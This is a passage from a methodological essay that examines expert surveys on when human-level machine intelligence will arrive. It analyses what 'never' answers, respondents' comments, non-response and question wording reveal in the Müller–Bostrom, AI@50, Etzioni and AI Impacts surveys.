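That would make more sense if they misread the option. After a list of 16 approaches, "No method will ever contribute to this aim" can be read as "no single method will get us there", which many enthusiasts believe. Respondents ticked nearly five options on average, and someone who chose cognitive science, neural networks and faster hardware might have added the last option to stress that HLMI would need them all. They would give ordinary dates and could belong to any of the four groups. Some people may also have misunderstood "this aim", because the form's introduction mentions the "original goals of intelligent machines". A respondent who took the aim to be a machine with a mind, as Tomas would have done, could tick "No method" and then give a year for machines doing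 most jobs.

The published 17.8% for "No method" may be wrong. At least one other figure in the table must be wrong, because Bayesian nets (a standard technique for reasoning with probabilities) get 2.6%, and no whole number of replies out of 169 or 170 gives that percentage. Four out of 169 is 2.4% and five is 3.0%. But 44 out of 169 is 26.0%, so the decimal point may be misplaced. The opposite error would turn three ticks for "No method", or 1.78%, into 17.8%, and three would be close to the two "nevers" in the 10% row. The only reason to suspect this second error is that it would neatly explain the mismatch, which is not evidence that it happened.

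Misreading fits the published facts better than doubt, protest or blank answers do, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Until someone can link the two sets of ticks, the 17.8% should not be used as an estimate of how many experts thought HLMI impossible.

### Questions that assumed HLMI would exist

The remaining two questions about AI began with an instruction to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". The third was how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The fourth required people to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

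Ingrid, who gives HLMI one chance in a thousand, can answer both. She needs only to imagine the unlikely case and say what would follow. In symbols, if H stands for HLMI existing at some point and S for machines surpassing people within the following 30 years:

P(S given H) = P(S and H) / P(H)

If a respondent puts the chance of HLMI at one in 1,000, and the chance of both HLMI and the outcome in question at one in 2,000, she divides the second by the first and answers 50%. For someone certain that HLMI is impossible, the same formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Someone who thinks the concept of HLMI is nonsense can't imagine the case.

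Such people may repeat their denial instead. Ziemke objected that non-believers had to assume what they did not believe in order to answer the two questions, and asked whether this would make the answers hard to interpret. Another respondent, Mark Bishop, wrote in the PT-AI comments that his view forced him to answer "never" to the second question and "zero" to the third. His comment suggests that by answering "zero" he was repeating his doubt that HLMI would ever exist, although the answer looks like a forecast that HLMI would not lead to anything more powerful.

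How much this distorts the results depends on how many people did it. The average answer to the third question was 62% for the 30-year period. If two of the 170 replies contained a zero like Bishop's, everyone else averaged about 63%, but if 30 did, the rest averaged about 75%. The uncertainty about the "No method" ticks therefore also affects how to interpret this average, even though the question seems unrelated to "never".

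On the fourth question, a disbeliever could not enter zero everywhere, because the form showed the total in red until it reached 100%. The obvious choice for a disbeliever was "more or less neutral". The PT-AI group, which included many critics of AI, gave that option an average of 23%, compared with 12% in the AGI group. Disbelievers who had to put their percentages somewhere could explain this gap, as could critics who sincerely expected HLMI to change little.

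On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, assuming that HLMI exists, so this figure is not an overall estimate of the danger. Someone who agreed with it but gave HLMI only a 60% chance of ever existing would put the chance of HLMI turning out badly at about 19%.

### The missing raw data

Most of these uncertainties would disappear if the individual replies were available. Müller and Bostrom promised to put them online, anonymously unless respondents had chosen to give their names, along with the basic results, the comments and a public version of the form. They published the public form, *Questionnaire* (Müller and Bostrom 2014), and told visitors there that they could find the results for both the invited experts and the general public on the project's polls page. The results page on the PT-AI website now contains only a citation of the 2016 chapter.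 When Müller and Bostrom reposted the paper in 2025, the text, tables and click counts were unchanged.

A simple spreadsheet with one line per reply would let anyone check whether the 30 people who ticked "No method" had also ticked other methods, and whether they had then given years, clicked "never" or left the dates blank. Readers could also see which groups the 28 "nevers" in the 90% row came from, which the published tables don't show, and whether the two "nevers" in the 10% row were one person counted twice.

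## Comments and refusals in the Müller–Bostrom survey

The individual replies are missing, but many of the respondents' comments are still online. The form ended with an optional box for a comment of up to 250 words. The survey received 170 replies, and the PT-AI website lists 70 comments. Some fill a long paragraph, while one says only that the writer is a computational linguist with an engineering background. Nobody asked respondents to explain a "never" answer, and only one commenter, Mark Bishop, mentions "never" as an answer to the question about dates.

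### Sorting the comments

Müller and Bostrom published the comments without classifying them. They remark only that a number of comments concerned the difficulty of formulating good questions, and "much fewer the difficulty of predicting". The published comments don't really support this, since at least a dozen writers say that AI is hard to predict. The table below gives this report's own classification, which uses the meanings of "never" set out earlier. Other readers would classify some of the comments differently. A comment counts under a meaning if the writer expresses the attitude behind it, whatever the writer ticked on the form, and the same comment can count under more than one meaning.

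| Attitude | Comments | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Considered disbelief that HLMI will come | 5 | Bishop, Spyropoulos, Ziemke, two anonymous |
| Concept rejection | 3 | Bishop, Pfeifer, one anonymous |
| Protest against the survey or its questions | 7 | Cooper, Sutton, Toth, van der Zant, Yampolskiy, Ziemke, one anonymous |
| Refusal to guess | 4 | Pfeifer, Toth, Wenzel, one anonymous |
| Emphatic "never" | 0 | |
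| Wish that nobody builds HLMI | 1 | one anonymous |
| None of these | 54 | |

The 20 entries above the last row come from 16 comments, because Bishop, Pfeifer, Toth and Ziemke each appear twice. Most of the other 54 comments are about the risks and benefits of AI, or about the commenter's own research. Several are plainly optimistic. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu, for example, expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025.

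Two comments in the last row were hard to classify. Tom Dietterich doubts that there will be a market for machines that act on their own at human speeds, and he sees no incentive to build HLMI with broad powers of action. That is nearly a considered "never" of the "possible, but nobody will build it" kind, though he doesn't predict that nobody will build it. Pei Wang believes AGI can be achieved but won't necessarily match people in most professions, because a machine with very different experience will solve different problems. His view is almost the reverse of that of Tomas, the imaginary respondent who expected machines to do every job without being intelligent.

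The counts don't show how common each meaning was among the 28 replies with a "never" in the 90% row. People who disliked the form had much more reason to comment than respondents like Maria, whose doubts fit the boxes. The page also doesn't show what any of the writers ticked, and Müller and Bostrom promised on the form to keep the answers anonymous even for people who signed their comments. But a single "submit" button sent the ticks and the comment together, so they could presumably have matched them. Forecasters' reasons are more useful when analysts can match them to the forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used 1.7 million words of participants' written rationales to describe the reasons for fast and slow forecasts of AI progress.

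Three comments on the page are signed "yes" and a fourth "if you'd like." The name field began "Please include my name with the comment", and these four writers evidently read it as a request for permission. This makes it a little more plausible that some respondents also misread "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

### Bishop's two reasons

Bishop, who was on the programme committee of the 2011 conference according to PT-AI's conference page, begins by objecting to the survey. He suspects that the sample is too optimistic, and he calls question 1 "ill-formed". His complaint about the question is directed at the definition of HLMI just above it. The definition doesn't specify what a profession is, and someone might expect machines to match people in several narrow professions by a certain year without accepting that they will match people in most professions at the same time.

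A better definition could deal with both points, but not with Bishop's next objection. He argues that general ability is very unlikely to be the sum of many small, separate systems. It would probably also need a "holistic" understanding, which he can't seriously imagine a machine achieving by running an algorithm. He illustrates this with a joke about the typical AI researcher, who can program, knows all about Tolkien, is shy with women and likes heavy metal. He suggests that these traits may not be independent, and that a machine would need all of them together to be a real AI researcher. He concludes that even someone who accepts that machines might match people in constrained jobs, such as piloting military drones, must answer "never" to the question about dates.

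So Bishop objects to how the concept is worded and also doesn't believe in the thing it was meant to describe. If a surveyor gave him a list of 100 professions and asked when a single machine would do 60 of them as well as a typical human, he would no longer object to the wording, but he would probably still answer "never". If the surveyor allowed a different machine for each profession, he might well give a year for many of them.

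His later publications suggest that the disbelief was no passing irritation with a form. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, gives three arguments that computation can't reproduce the whole of the human mind:

- Computers lack understanding. Bishop borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The man produces perfect replies in Chinese without understanding a word.
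- Computers lack consciousness. Bishop argues that if running a program were enough to produce experience, one could match the successive states of a rock to the steps of the same program, and the rock would have the experience too. He finds this absurd and so rejects the assumption.
- Computers lack mathematical insight. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematicians can see the truth of certain statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked this argument fiercely.

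Two of these are about what goes on inside a machine, and somebody could accept both and still expect machines to do most jobs, as Tomas does. But Bishop draws a conclusion about performance. He expects computers to keep improving at particular tasks, and a person working with an AI system to remain more powerful than the system alone. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop 2021) still describes an unbridgeable gap between how machines solve problems and people's general ability to solve them. His "never" was therefore a relevant answer to a question about professions, whether or not his arguments for it are right.

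An anonymous respondent made the same complaint about the definition but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify. If it would, they said, it isn't clear "that the target has not been reached already", depending on how one divides work into professions. An objection to the concept of HLMI therefore doesn't show whether the respondent expects it early or late.

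Müller and Bostrom had defined HLMI by behaviour partly to avoid arguments about what intelligence is. *Report for “The Reasoner”* (Müller, 2011) describes two camps at the conference in Thessaloniki. One thought that intelligence requires certain mental properties and asked whether artificial systems could have them. The other wanted more intelligent behaviour and didn't aim for mental properties directly. Müller places much of the discussion, including Bishop's work on meaning, in the first camp. Respondents from that camp could easily read mental properties into a definition that left them out.

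### Disbelief in words and in the boxes

The other disbelievers are less absolute than Bishop. Tom Ziemke, an invited speaker at the conference, writes that most of the questionnaire only makes sense for people who believe HLMI is possible, and that "obviously not all of us do". He says question 1 lacked an option for doubters, and he also suggests a stronger option for people convinced that the aim will never be achieved. The three "never" boxes in question 2 already let respondents distinguish doubt from conviction, but the form had no instructions for doing so, and Ziemke doesn't mention the boxes.

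C. D. Spyropoulos believes that digital machines can take over only specific tasks within human professions, such as deciding whether a website is pornographic. He doesn't think they will combine many human abilities. But he adds that biological computers might behave much more like humans, and that this rather frightens him. One anonymous writer lists things people can do, including scrambling eggs, telling jokes, buying a house and putting on a necklace, and finds it hard to imagine that machines will ever reach "all human capability". Another says that AI will get nowhere worthwhile until researchers take Hubert Dreyfus's objections into account.

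Nobody can match these comments to individual ticks, but only two replies had a "never" in the 10% row. At least three of the five disbelievers therefore either gave a year by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI or skipped that row.

They could plausibly have given a year. Spyropoulos may have allowed for biological computers, which the definition of HLMI doesn't exclude. The writer who mentioned scrambled eggs was thinking of everything humans can do, but the question was only about most professions. The admirer of Dreyfus attached a condition that researchers might one day meet. Ziemke, if he doubted that HLMI would ever exist but wasn't convinced it wouldn't, could have given it a 30% chance and entered a year in the 10% row without contradicting himself. Most of the five either did not say on the form that HLMI will never exist or did not answer, though an analyst who had only the comments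 might count all five as believing it.

### Objectors who expect HLMI

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method of training machines by trial and error), wrote one of the most hostile comments, concluding that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". He accused the questioners of naïveté for apparently assuming that human performance means the performance of people without technological aids. He also objected that question 4 treats the impact on humanity as a single thing, though people differ about what is good, and gives no baseline for comparison.

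Sutton's slides *Creating Human-level AI* give a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never does. He gave the same figures for 2030 and 2040 after winning the 2024 Turing Award, in an interview for BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*. These forecasts suggest that a "never" from him in the survey would not be a protest or a sign that he thought little of AI's prospects.

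Sutton's 10% would put him almost exactly on the border between a year and "never" in the 90% row. But the main obstacle on his slides is that humanity may destroy itself first, and Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume no major disruption of science. On that assumption his probability of never should be below 10%, and he should have entered a year in every row. (His slides describe a machine as intelligent as a person, which is a slightly different milestone.)

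Roman Yampolskiy calls the arrival date of HLMI "completely irrelevant", whether it is 20 or 500 years away, because he thinks only its impact matters. Tijn van der Zant, who builds software for robots, also says people should ask which research will make HLMI helpful instead of when it will arrive, and he expects to see it this century. Neither comment suggests any doubt that it will come. The remaining protests are harder to interpret. Bridget Cooper isn't sure of the value of "all this guessing" and finds the questions full of assumptions, though she writes of HLMI "if and when it emerges". An anonymous writer sees nothing special about AI and calls the questionnaire boring.

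These comments are a warning against treating a protest as a hidden "never", though they don't show how many protesters ticked the box.

### Having no estimate

Mate Toth says that "it" (presumably progress in AI) is non-linear and so unpredictable, that this makes the questions "kind of meaningless", and that of course he doesn't know. He seems to mean that nobody can work out an answer, which is a refusal to guess rather than concept rejection, because his reason has nothing to do with the definition of HLMI. When he says he doesn't know, he may also mean that he is unsure whether AI is unpredictable.

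Rolf Pfeifer, a keynote speaker at the conference, wasn't sure what "most human professions" meant, or what to do about professions that humans don't practise. He said that new professions appear all the time, and he expected the whole landscape of professions to have changed by the time HLMI arrives, "if ever". He enjoyed thinking about the issues but found it extremely hard to give informed answers "that go beyond mere guessing", especially to fuzzy questions.

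Pfeifer doesn't say that he left the boxes empty, and he may well have entered his guesses. If he did, Müller and Bostrom's averages give them the same weight as other people's carefully considered dates. The same is true of Robert Wenzel, who calls the arrival of AGI "nearly impossible" to predict but hopes to see it. The survey had no "don't know" box, so people who couldn't justify an estimate may have entered a year as easily as "never".

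Another expert wrote back before answering to say that they could not tell what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom report that they persuaded this expert to respond, but the answer presumably looks like any other in the data. An anonymous respondent, whose interest in AI is in helping people improve their own intelligence, said more bluntly that they had "no interest or opinion" about the questions.

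No respondent used the comment box for an emphatic "never". This isn't surprising, because people who can write a sentence can simply say "after many decades", as one respondent did. Only one comment clearly expresses a wish. Its anonymous writer recalls that most people gave up their fantasies of holidays on the moon, and says that people will "hopefully" give up their dreams of robot slaves too, and that HLMI won't be a research priority for very long. The comment is partly a forecast, since a field that loses interest in HLMI is unlikely to build it. But the writer doesn't say how likely that is, and would have been hard to classify even in an interview.

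### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom knew that people who think HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, might be less willing to take part. Their letter to the most-cited authors therefore asked even those who thought the exercise futile to answer, explaining that the survey would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied. The same letter said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and that title probably did not reassure sceptics.

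Dreyfus, another keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part in the survey. In a reply that Müller and Bostrom quote with his permission, he calls the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". He says that any discussion of imminent superintelligence is misguided and shows no understanding of how all work in AI has failed. According to Müller, Dreyfus had warned in his keynote against the "first step fallacy", the belief that an early success makes the remaining steps straightforward. Bishop illustrates the fallacy with a monkey that gets slightly closer to the moon by climbing a tree.

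Bishop's comment and Dreyfus's refusal both mix an objection to the survey with doubt about AI, and Bishop cites Dreyfus in support of his "never". Of the two, only Bishop's view is among the results, assuming he ticked the answer he said he was forced to. Dreyfus's refusal doesn't show how he would have answered, because he was attacking talk of *imminent* superintelligence and did not say whether HLMI could come in some later century. Müller and Bostrom call his response characteristic, which suggests that they received others like it, but they don't say how many.

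To find out what the silent majority thought, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, one from PT-AI and two from the TOP100. Müller and Bostrom published only how far the new answers lay from each group's mean and median, but adding these differences back gives the approximate years:

| | 10% row | 50% row | 90% row |
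|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: the new respondent | 2031 | 2083 or 2103 | 2245 or 2249 |
| PT-AI: earlier median | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| TOP100: average of the two new respondents | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |
| TOP100: earlier median | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

(The PT-AI respondent has two possible years in two of the cells because the mean and the median give different results, so at least one published figure must be slightly wrong.)

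Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents would expect HLMI later. This is fair for the TOP100 pair, who expected it remarkably soon, but less so for the PT-AI respondent. Müller and Bostrom note that this person's dates were earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. The median is a better guide to a typical member of the group, because a few extremely late answers pulled the mean far into the future. The respondent's date was 55 years later than the median for a 50% chance of HLMI and 169 years later for a 90% chance.

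Three answers are too few to settle the matter. If half of all non-respondents would have ticked "never" in the 50% row, there would be a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) that none of three picked at random would have done so. If the share were 63%, the chance would still be about 5%. The three were also not a random sample, because 25 of the 28 people still did not respond after a personal appeal. Someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would presumably have been among the 25.

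The missing replies could change the result considerably, because 379 of the 549 people invited did not respond. If the nonrespondents held the same views as the respondents, about 4% of the whole group would have ticked "never" in the 50% row. If half of the nonrespondents would have ticked it, the figure would be about 36%. The follow-up does not rule out the higher figure, but it provides no evidence that the true share was so high. Later surveys are at least as exposed to this problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the response rate in its 2023 survey was 15%, about half the rate in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

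## How question wording and answer options change the number of "never" answers

Müller and Bostrom asked all four of their groups the same question about dates, so their results can't show how many people would have answered "never" to a different wording. The 2006 AI@50 conference allows a rough comparison, because on one day its organisers asked the same audience several questions about simulating the mind.

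### Three votes at AI@50

The audience answered 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. Müller and Bostrom got the results from the organisers and published three from the first day, each about the earliest date at which something would happen:

| Earliest date at which... | Voters | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines can "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
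| we understand the brain's "basic operations (mental steps)" well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought | 89 | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |
| we understand the brain's architecture well enough to create one | 110 | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) |

The share of voters who answered "never" was about three times as high on the first question, about when machines would simulate every aspect of intelligence, as on the last, about when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought. People who voted "never" in protest, or because they thought the mind was beyond the reach of science, had the same reason to do so on both questions. Assuming everyone who voted on the last question had also voted on the first, 13 people dropped out in between. Even if all 13 had answered "never" to the first question, 37 of its 50 "never" voters were still voting,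 and only 15 people answered "never" to the last. So at least 22 people who answered "never" to the first question gave a date on the last.

The vote on mental steps can't support the same argument, because 34 fewer people took part. If those 34 had all answered "never" to the first question, the other 16 people who answered "never" could have done so again, and abstentions alone would explain most of the fall from 41% to 21%.

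The questions are about different events, so the 22 or more people who switched weren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone might expect neuroscientists to work out how the brain is organised but doubt that anyone will build a machine with all of its abilities. "Every other aspect" is also very demanding. A voter who thought machines would match people in everything except humour would have to answer "never" to the first question, but could give a date for the other two, which are only about "human thought".

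AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats two cautions from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. One is that voters may have thought the first question was partly about machine consciousness. This would help explain why the number of "never" votes varied across the three questions, since someone convinced that no machine will ever be conscious has less reason to vote "never" on the other two.

Muehlhauser also cautions that many of the voters were probably students. The programme, Dartmouth College's *AI@50* (2006), mentions 25 young postdocs invited with grant support, and Müller and Bostrom say the guests also included graduate students funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This makes the 41% a poor estimate of what experts believed in 2006, but it doesn't explain the differences between the questions unless students joined or left between votes.

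The wording of the first question goes back to the proposal for the 1956 meeting. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, quotes the proposal's conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning" and every other feature of intelligence, because people could describe them precisely enough. Some people at the anniversary may have been voting on whether this conjecture was right. But the poll left out "in principle", so a voter who accepted the conjecture but doubted that anyone would ever finish the work could also choose "never".

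The totals provide little evidence that voters who chose "never" were exaggerating and meant "not for a very long time". If they were, many of their votes should have moved to "more than 50 years" on the less demanding question about architecture. But that option's share barely changed, from 41% on the first question to 40% on the architecture question, while the share expecting success within 50 years rose from 19% to 46%. The totals can't rule out that some voters moved from "never" to "more than 50 years" while equally many moved from there to an earlier date.

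### Etzioni's four options

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honour for researchers with long records of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent one anonymous question to 193 fellows. It gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows answered:

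- in the next 10 years: none
- in the next 10–25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- never: 25% (20 people)

The quarter of AAAI fellows who answered "never" to Etzioni is far above the 4% of Müller and Bostrom's replies with a "never" in the 50% row, but superintelligence is a much harder milestone than their HLMI. Their most-cited authors, the group most like the AAAI fellows, gave a median chance of only 50% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. Many researchers who expected HLMI could therefore have answered "never" to Etzioni without changing their minds. Etzioni's answer options, like those at AI@50, also stated no probability, so a fellow who thought superintelligence 40% likely could have answered "never".

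The question named Bostrom and his book, which may have annoyed some fellows enough to answer in protest. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats some comments that Etzioni published. One fellow described Bostrom as "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump. That fellow may have ticked "never", or may have expected superintelligence in, say, 2060 and only disliked how Bostrom talked about it.

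Another fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." This fellow found "more than 25 years" much too weak but still did not use "never" for emphasis, so at least one respondent took the word literally. Others who expected centuries may have chosen "never", because the last dated option covered everything from 2042 onward. Inverse reports that Etzioni thought many fellows would have picked "several centuries from now" if he had offered it. Offering it would have shown whether any of the 20 who chose "never" preferred that answer.

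Etzioni added the 67.5% to the 25% and reported that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". This total groups anyone who expected superintelligence in 2045 with anyone who thought it impossible.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to Etzioni's interpretation in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he said Etzioni had completely misconstrued his response. Dafoe and Russell point out that Bostrom could have given the same answer, because he thought the dates in his own surveys put too little probability on late arrival. They add that the poll's results would also have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI "inevitable".

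The 75% comes from adding the same 54 fellows to the 6 who gave an earlier date. Dafoe and Russell offered it to show how much the grouping mattered, but as a finding it would be no better than Etzioni's. A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" might still have thought it 30% likely that superintelligence would never arrive, and the question's wording presupposed that "we will achieve" it. The poll supports the weaker conclusion that 20 of 80 fellows preferred "never" to any of the dates offered.

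In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and defended his article as a source of data. He left the differences over "details" for time to settle.

### Average answers of a million years

The AI Impacts surveys have no "never" option, so respondents who think a milestone will never be reached have to express that some other way. AI Impacts also discourages people from refusing to guess. Its 2022 form acknowledges "substantial uncertainties" at the start but asks for their current best guesses.

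Some respondents get a question about HLMI, which in these surveys means unaided machines that do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get one about the "full automation of labour", which means that for every *occupation*, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply. Both versions tell people to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible and not about what employers will adopt. Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers from 2023:

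| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance, median | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance, median | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance, median | 50 | 100 |
| Years until a 90% chance, 85th percentile | 100 | 500 |
| Years until a 90% chance, mean | 457,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations), median | 50% | 10% |
| The same chance, 15th percentile | 10% | 0% |

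A few "never" answers can produce a mean of about a million years even when the median is 100. Grace and colleagues entered each typed "never" as 100,000,000 years, so one "never" and 99 answers of "50 years" give a mean of just over a million years, although nobody gave an answer near that.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards to limit how many people typed the word, provided that Adamczewski's figures include the replacement, as their size suggests. Each "never" adds 100,000,000 years to the total, so:

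share who typed "never" ≤ mean answer ÷ 100,000,000

At most about 1% of the answers could have been "never" for the 90% chance of automating every occupation, 0.8% for the 50% chance, and 0.5% for the 10% chance. For HLMI, the limit is just under 0.5% for the 90% chance and effectively zero for the other two. The mean HLMI answer was 1,310 years for a 50% chance and 41 years for a 10% chance, and one "never" among all 2,778 participants would have raised either mean to at least 36,000 years.

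These are upper limits, because a few people typing enormous numbers would have the same effect on the means. But if the means do come mostly from typed "nevers", about half of the people who typed "never" in the 90% row for occupations also typed it in the 10% row. By the row-by-row rule, they gave full automation less than a 10% chance of ever becoming possible. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 2 of the 28 could have been that sceptical. Typed "nevers" plausibly come mainly from people with strong views, since someone with Maria's mild doubts would probably enter a large number rather than struggle with the form.

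Many more respondents may therefore have meant "never" than the form recorded. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a "never" box, and 16.5% of replies in the 90% row were "never", even though its milestone is easier to reach than either of these. The comparison is imperfect because a decade of AI progress separates the two surveys and different people took part. Still, at least 15% of those asked about occupations said it would take 500 years or more to reach a 90% chance. Some of them may have wanted a "never" box, while others presumably meant 500 years.

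### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The two AI Impacts milestones provide better evidence about wording than the AI@50 votes, because respondents should give nearly the same answer to both. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, and anyone who thinks full automation will never be possible should also think HLMI will never exist.

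The answers go the other way. Grace and colleagues combined the individual forecasts and got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The typed "nevers" follow the same pattern, with none in the 10% and 50% rows for HLMI and apparently some in both rows for occupations. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the sceptics are unlikely to have all received the occupations version.

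The order of the questions may be partly responsible. Before the question about full automation, respondents answer questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they think will be among the last to become automatable, and say when that will happen. Someone who names nursery teachers, for example, and decides that no machine will ever do their job better has already ruled out full automation. People who get the HLMI question aren't asked to look for the hardest case first. The phrase "every task" in that question is just as strict, but it's easier to read as "tasks in general".

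Adamczewski notes that only the HLMI questions include an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the version about occupations, a respondent could answer "never" because of a possible future war or collapse.

Readers mostly see results from the question about HLMI, which drew fewer "never" answers than the one about occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found 7 that reported a forecast date from either question. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for occupations.

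### What a zero can mean

Half of the respondents got fixed-year questions, where someone who thinks the event will never happen can answer 0% for every period. At least 15% of those asked about occupations gave full automation a 0% chance within 50 years. For HLMI, the 15th-percentile answer was a 10% chance within 40 years, so 0% answers were rarer even though the period was shorter.

However, respondents who answer 0% don't necessarily mean "never". The median answer for full automation within 10 years was also 0%, which reflects the common opinion that it won't come that soon. Even someone who answers 0% for 50 years may mean 0.3% and round down. AI Impacts also suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% to the survey's questions on human extinction stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

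The format of the number can affect answers even more than the format of the question. AI Impacts mentions a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group was asked for the chance of human extinction as "1-in-X" odds, after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have replicated the finding, and that the smaller numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. But if the effect is real, asking for percentages could make people who think an event is practically impossible seem only moderately doubtful.

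Adamczewski also used the curves fitted to each person's answers to see how opinion was distributed. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster of people with probabilities near 0 and another with probabilities near 1, and he calls opinion "extremely polarised". He found no such split for HLMI in any year.

Part of the split between the clusters may come from the question format, so the lower cluster may not consist only of people who would have answered "never". Questions that ask for the probability by a fixed year produce later forecasts than questions that ask for the year when a fixed probability is reached. For HLMI, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years when asked for a probability, and within 20 years when asked for a date. If the same thing happened with occupations, people asked for probabilities would tend to land in the lower cluster and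 people asked for dates in the upper one. Nobody was asked about 2080 or 2100, so each person's position in those years depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond their answers.

These very late forecasts greatly affect the published dates. Grace and colleagues averaged the individual curves. If a fifth of the curves are still near zero in some year, the average can't be much above 80%, even if everyone else is certain. With this method, the chance of full automation reaches 80% only in 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI. Adamczewski prefers the median curve, which passes 80% in 2103 when he combines the two milestones. A minority of disbelievers affects the median much less, because the median is the same whether the most sceptical people expect full automation in 3000 or never.

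Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which forecasters often recommend because it gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. However, a single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole group's result zero, unless somebody else has answered 100%, in which case the result is undefined. The survey had too many zeros for him to use this method.

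### Blanks and comments

People who think an event will never happen can also skip the question. AI Impacts says that people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. The most-skipped question, which 90% answered, asked how many years it would be until the occupation of AI researcher would be automatable. Some who skipped it may have believed that their job will never be automated, and others may have found the prospect uncomfortable to think about.

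An average of 4% of answers were blank, while at most 1% of respondents typed "never". The blanks could therefore include more people who believe the answer is "never" than the typed answers do, but not as many as the 25% Etzioni found.

People who object to these surveys seem mostly to decline them. In 2024, AI Impacts gave invitees who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them wanted to keep such research from slowing AI progress or drawing attention away from other problems toward "long-term" risks. Neither reason is about whether HLMI will ever exist.

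The 2022 form had an optional box after most groups of questions for comments on how respondents had interpreted them, and another for the considerations behind their answers. A comment next to a typed "never" or a row of zeros would show what the person meant. The Müller–Bostrom comments can't show this because nobody can match them to the ticks. AI Impacts also tested its questions by having people say what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey, and notes from those sessions could help too. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every round, including the one in 2024, so comments matched to answers could be compared across several years.

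### A question with no option below "slow"

The AI Impacts forms let respondents type "never". In late 2025 a dispute began over a question that didn't, from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues had described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panelists had to divide 100% among them. The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one.

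In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. Bouchard also thought that starting the scale so high might pull everyone's answers upward, and would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI more or less stagnates.

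One of the report's authors replied that the instructions asked which scenario would *best match* events, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, that other questions covered a wider range, and that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025.

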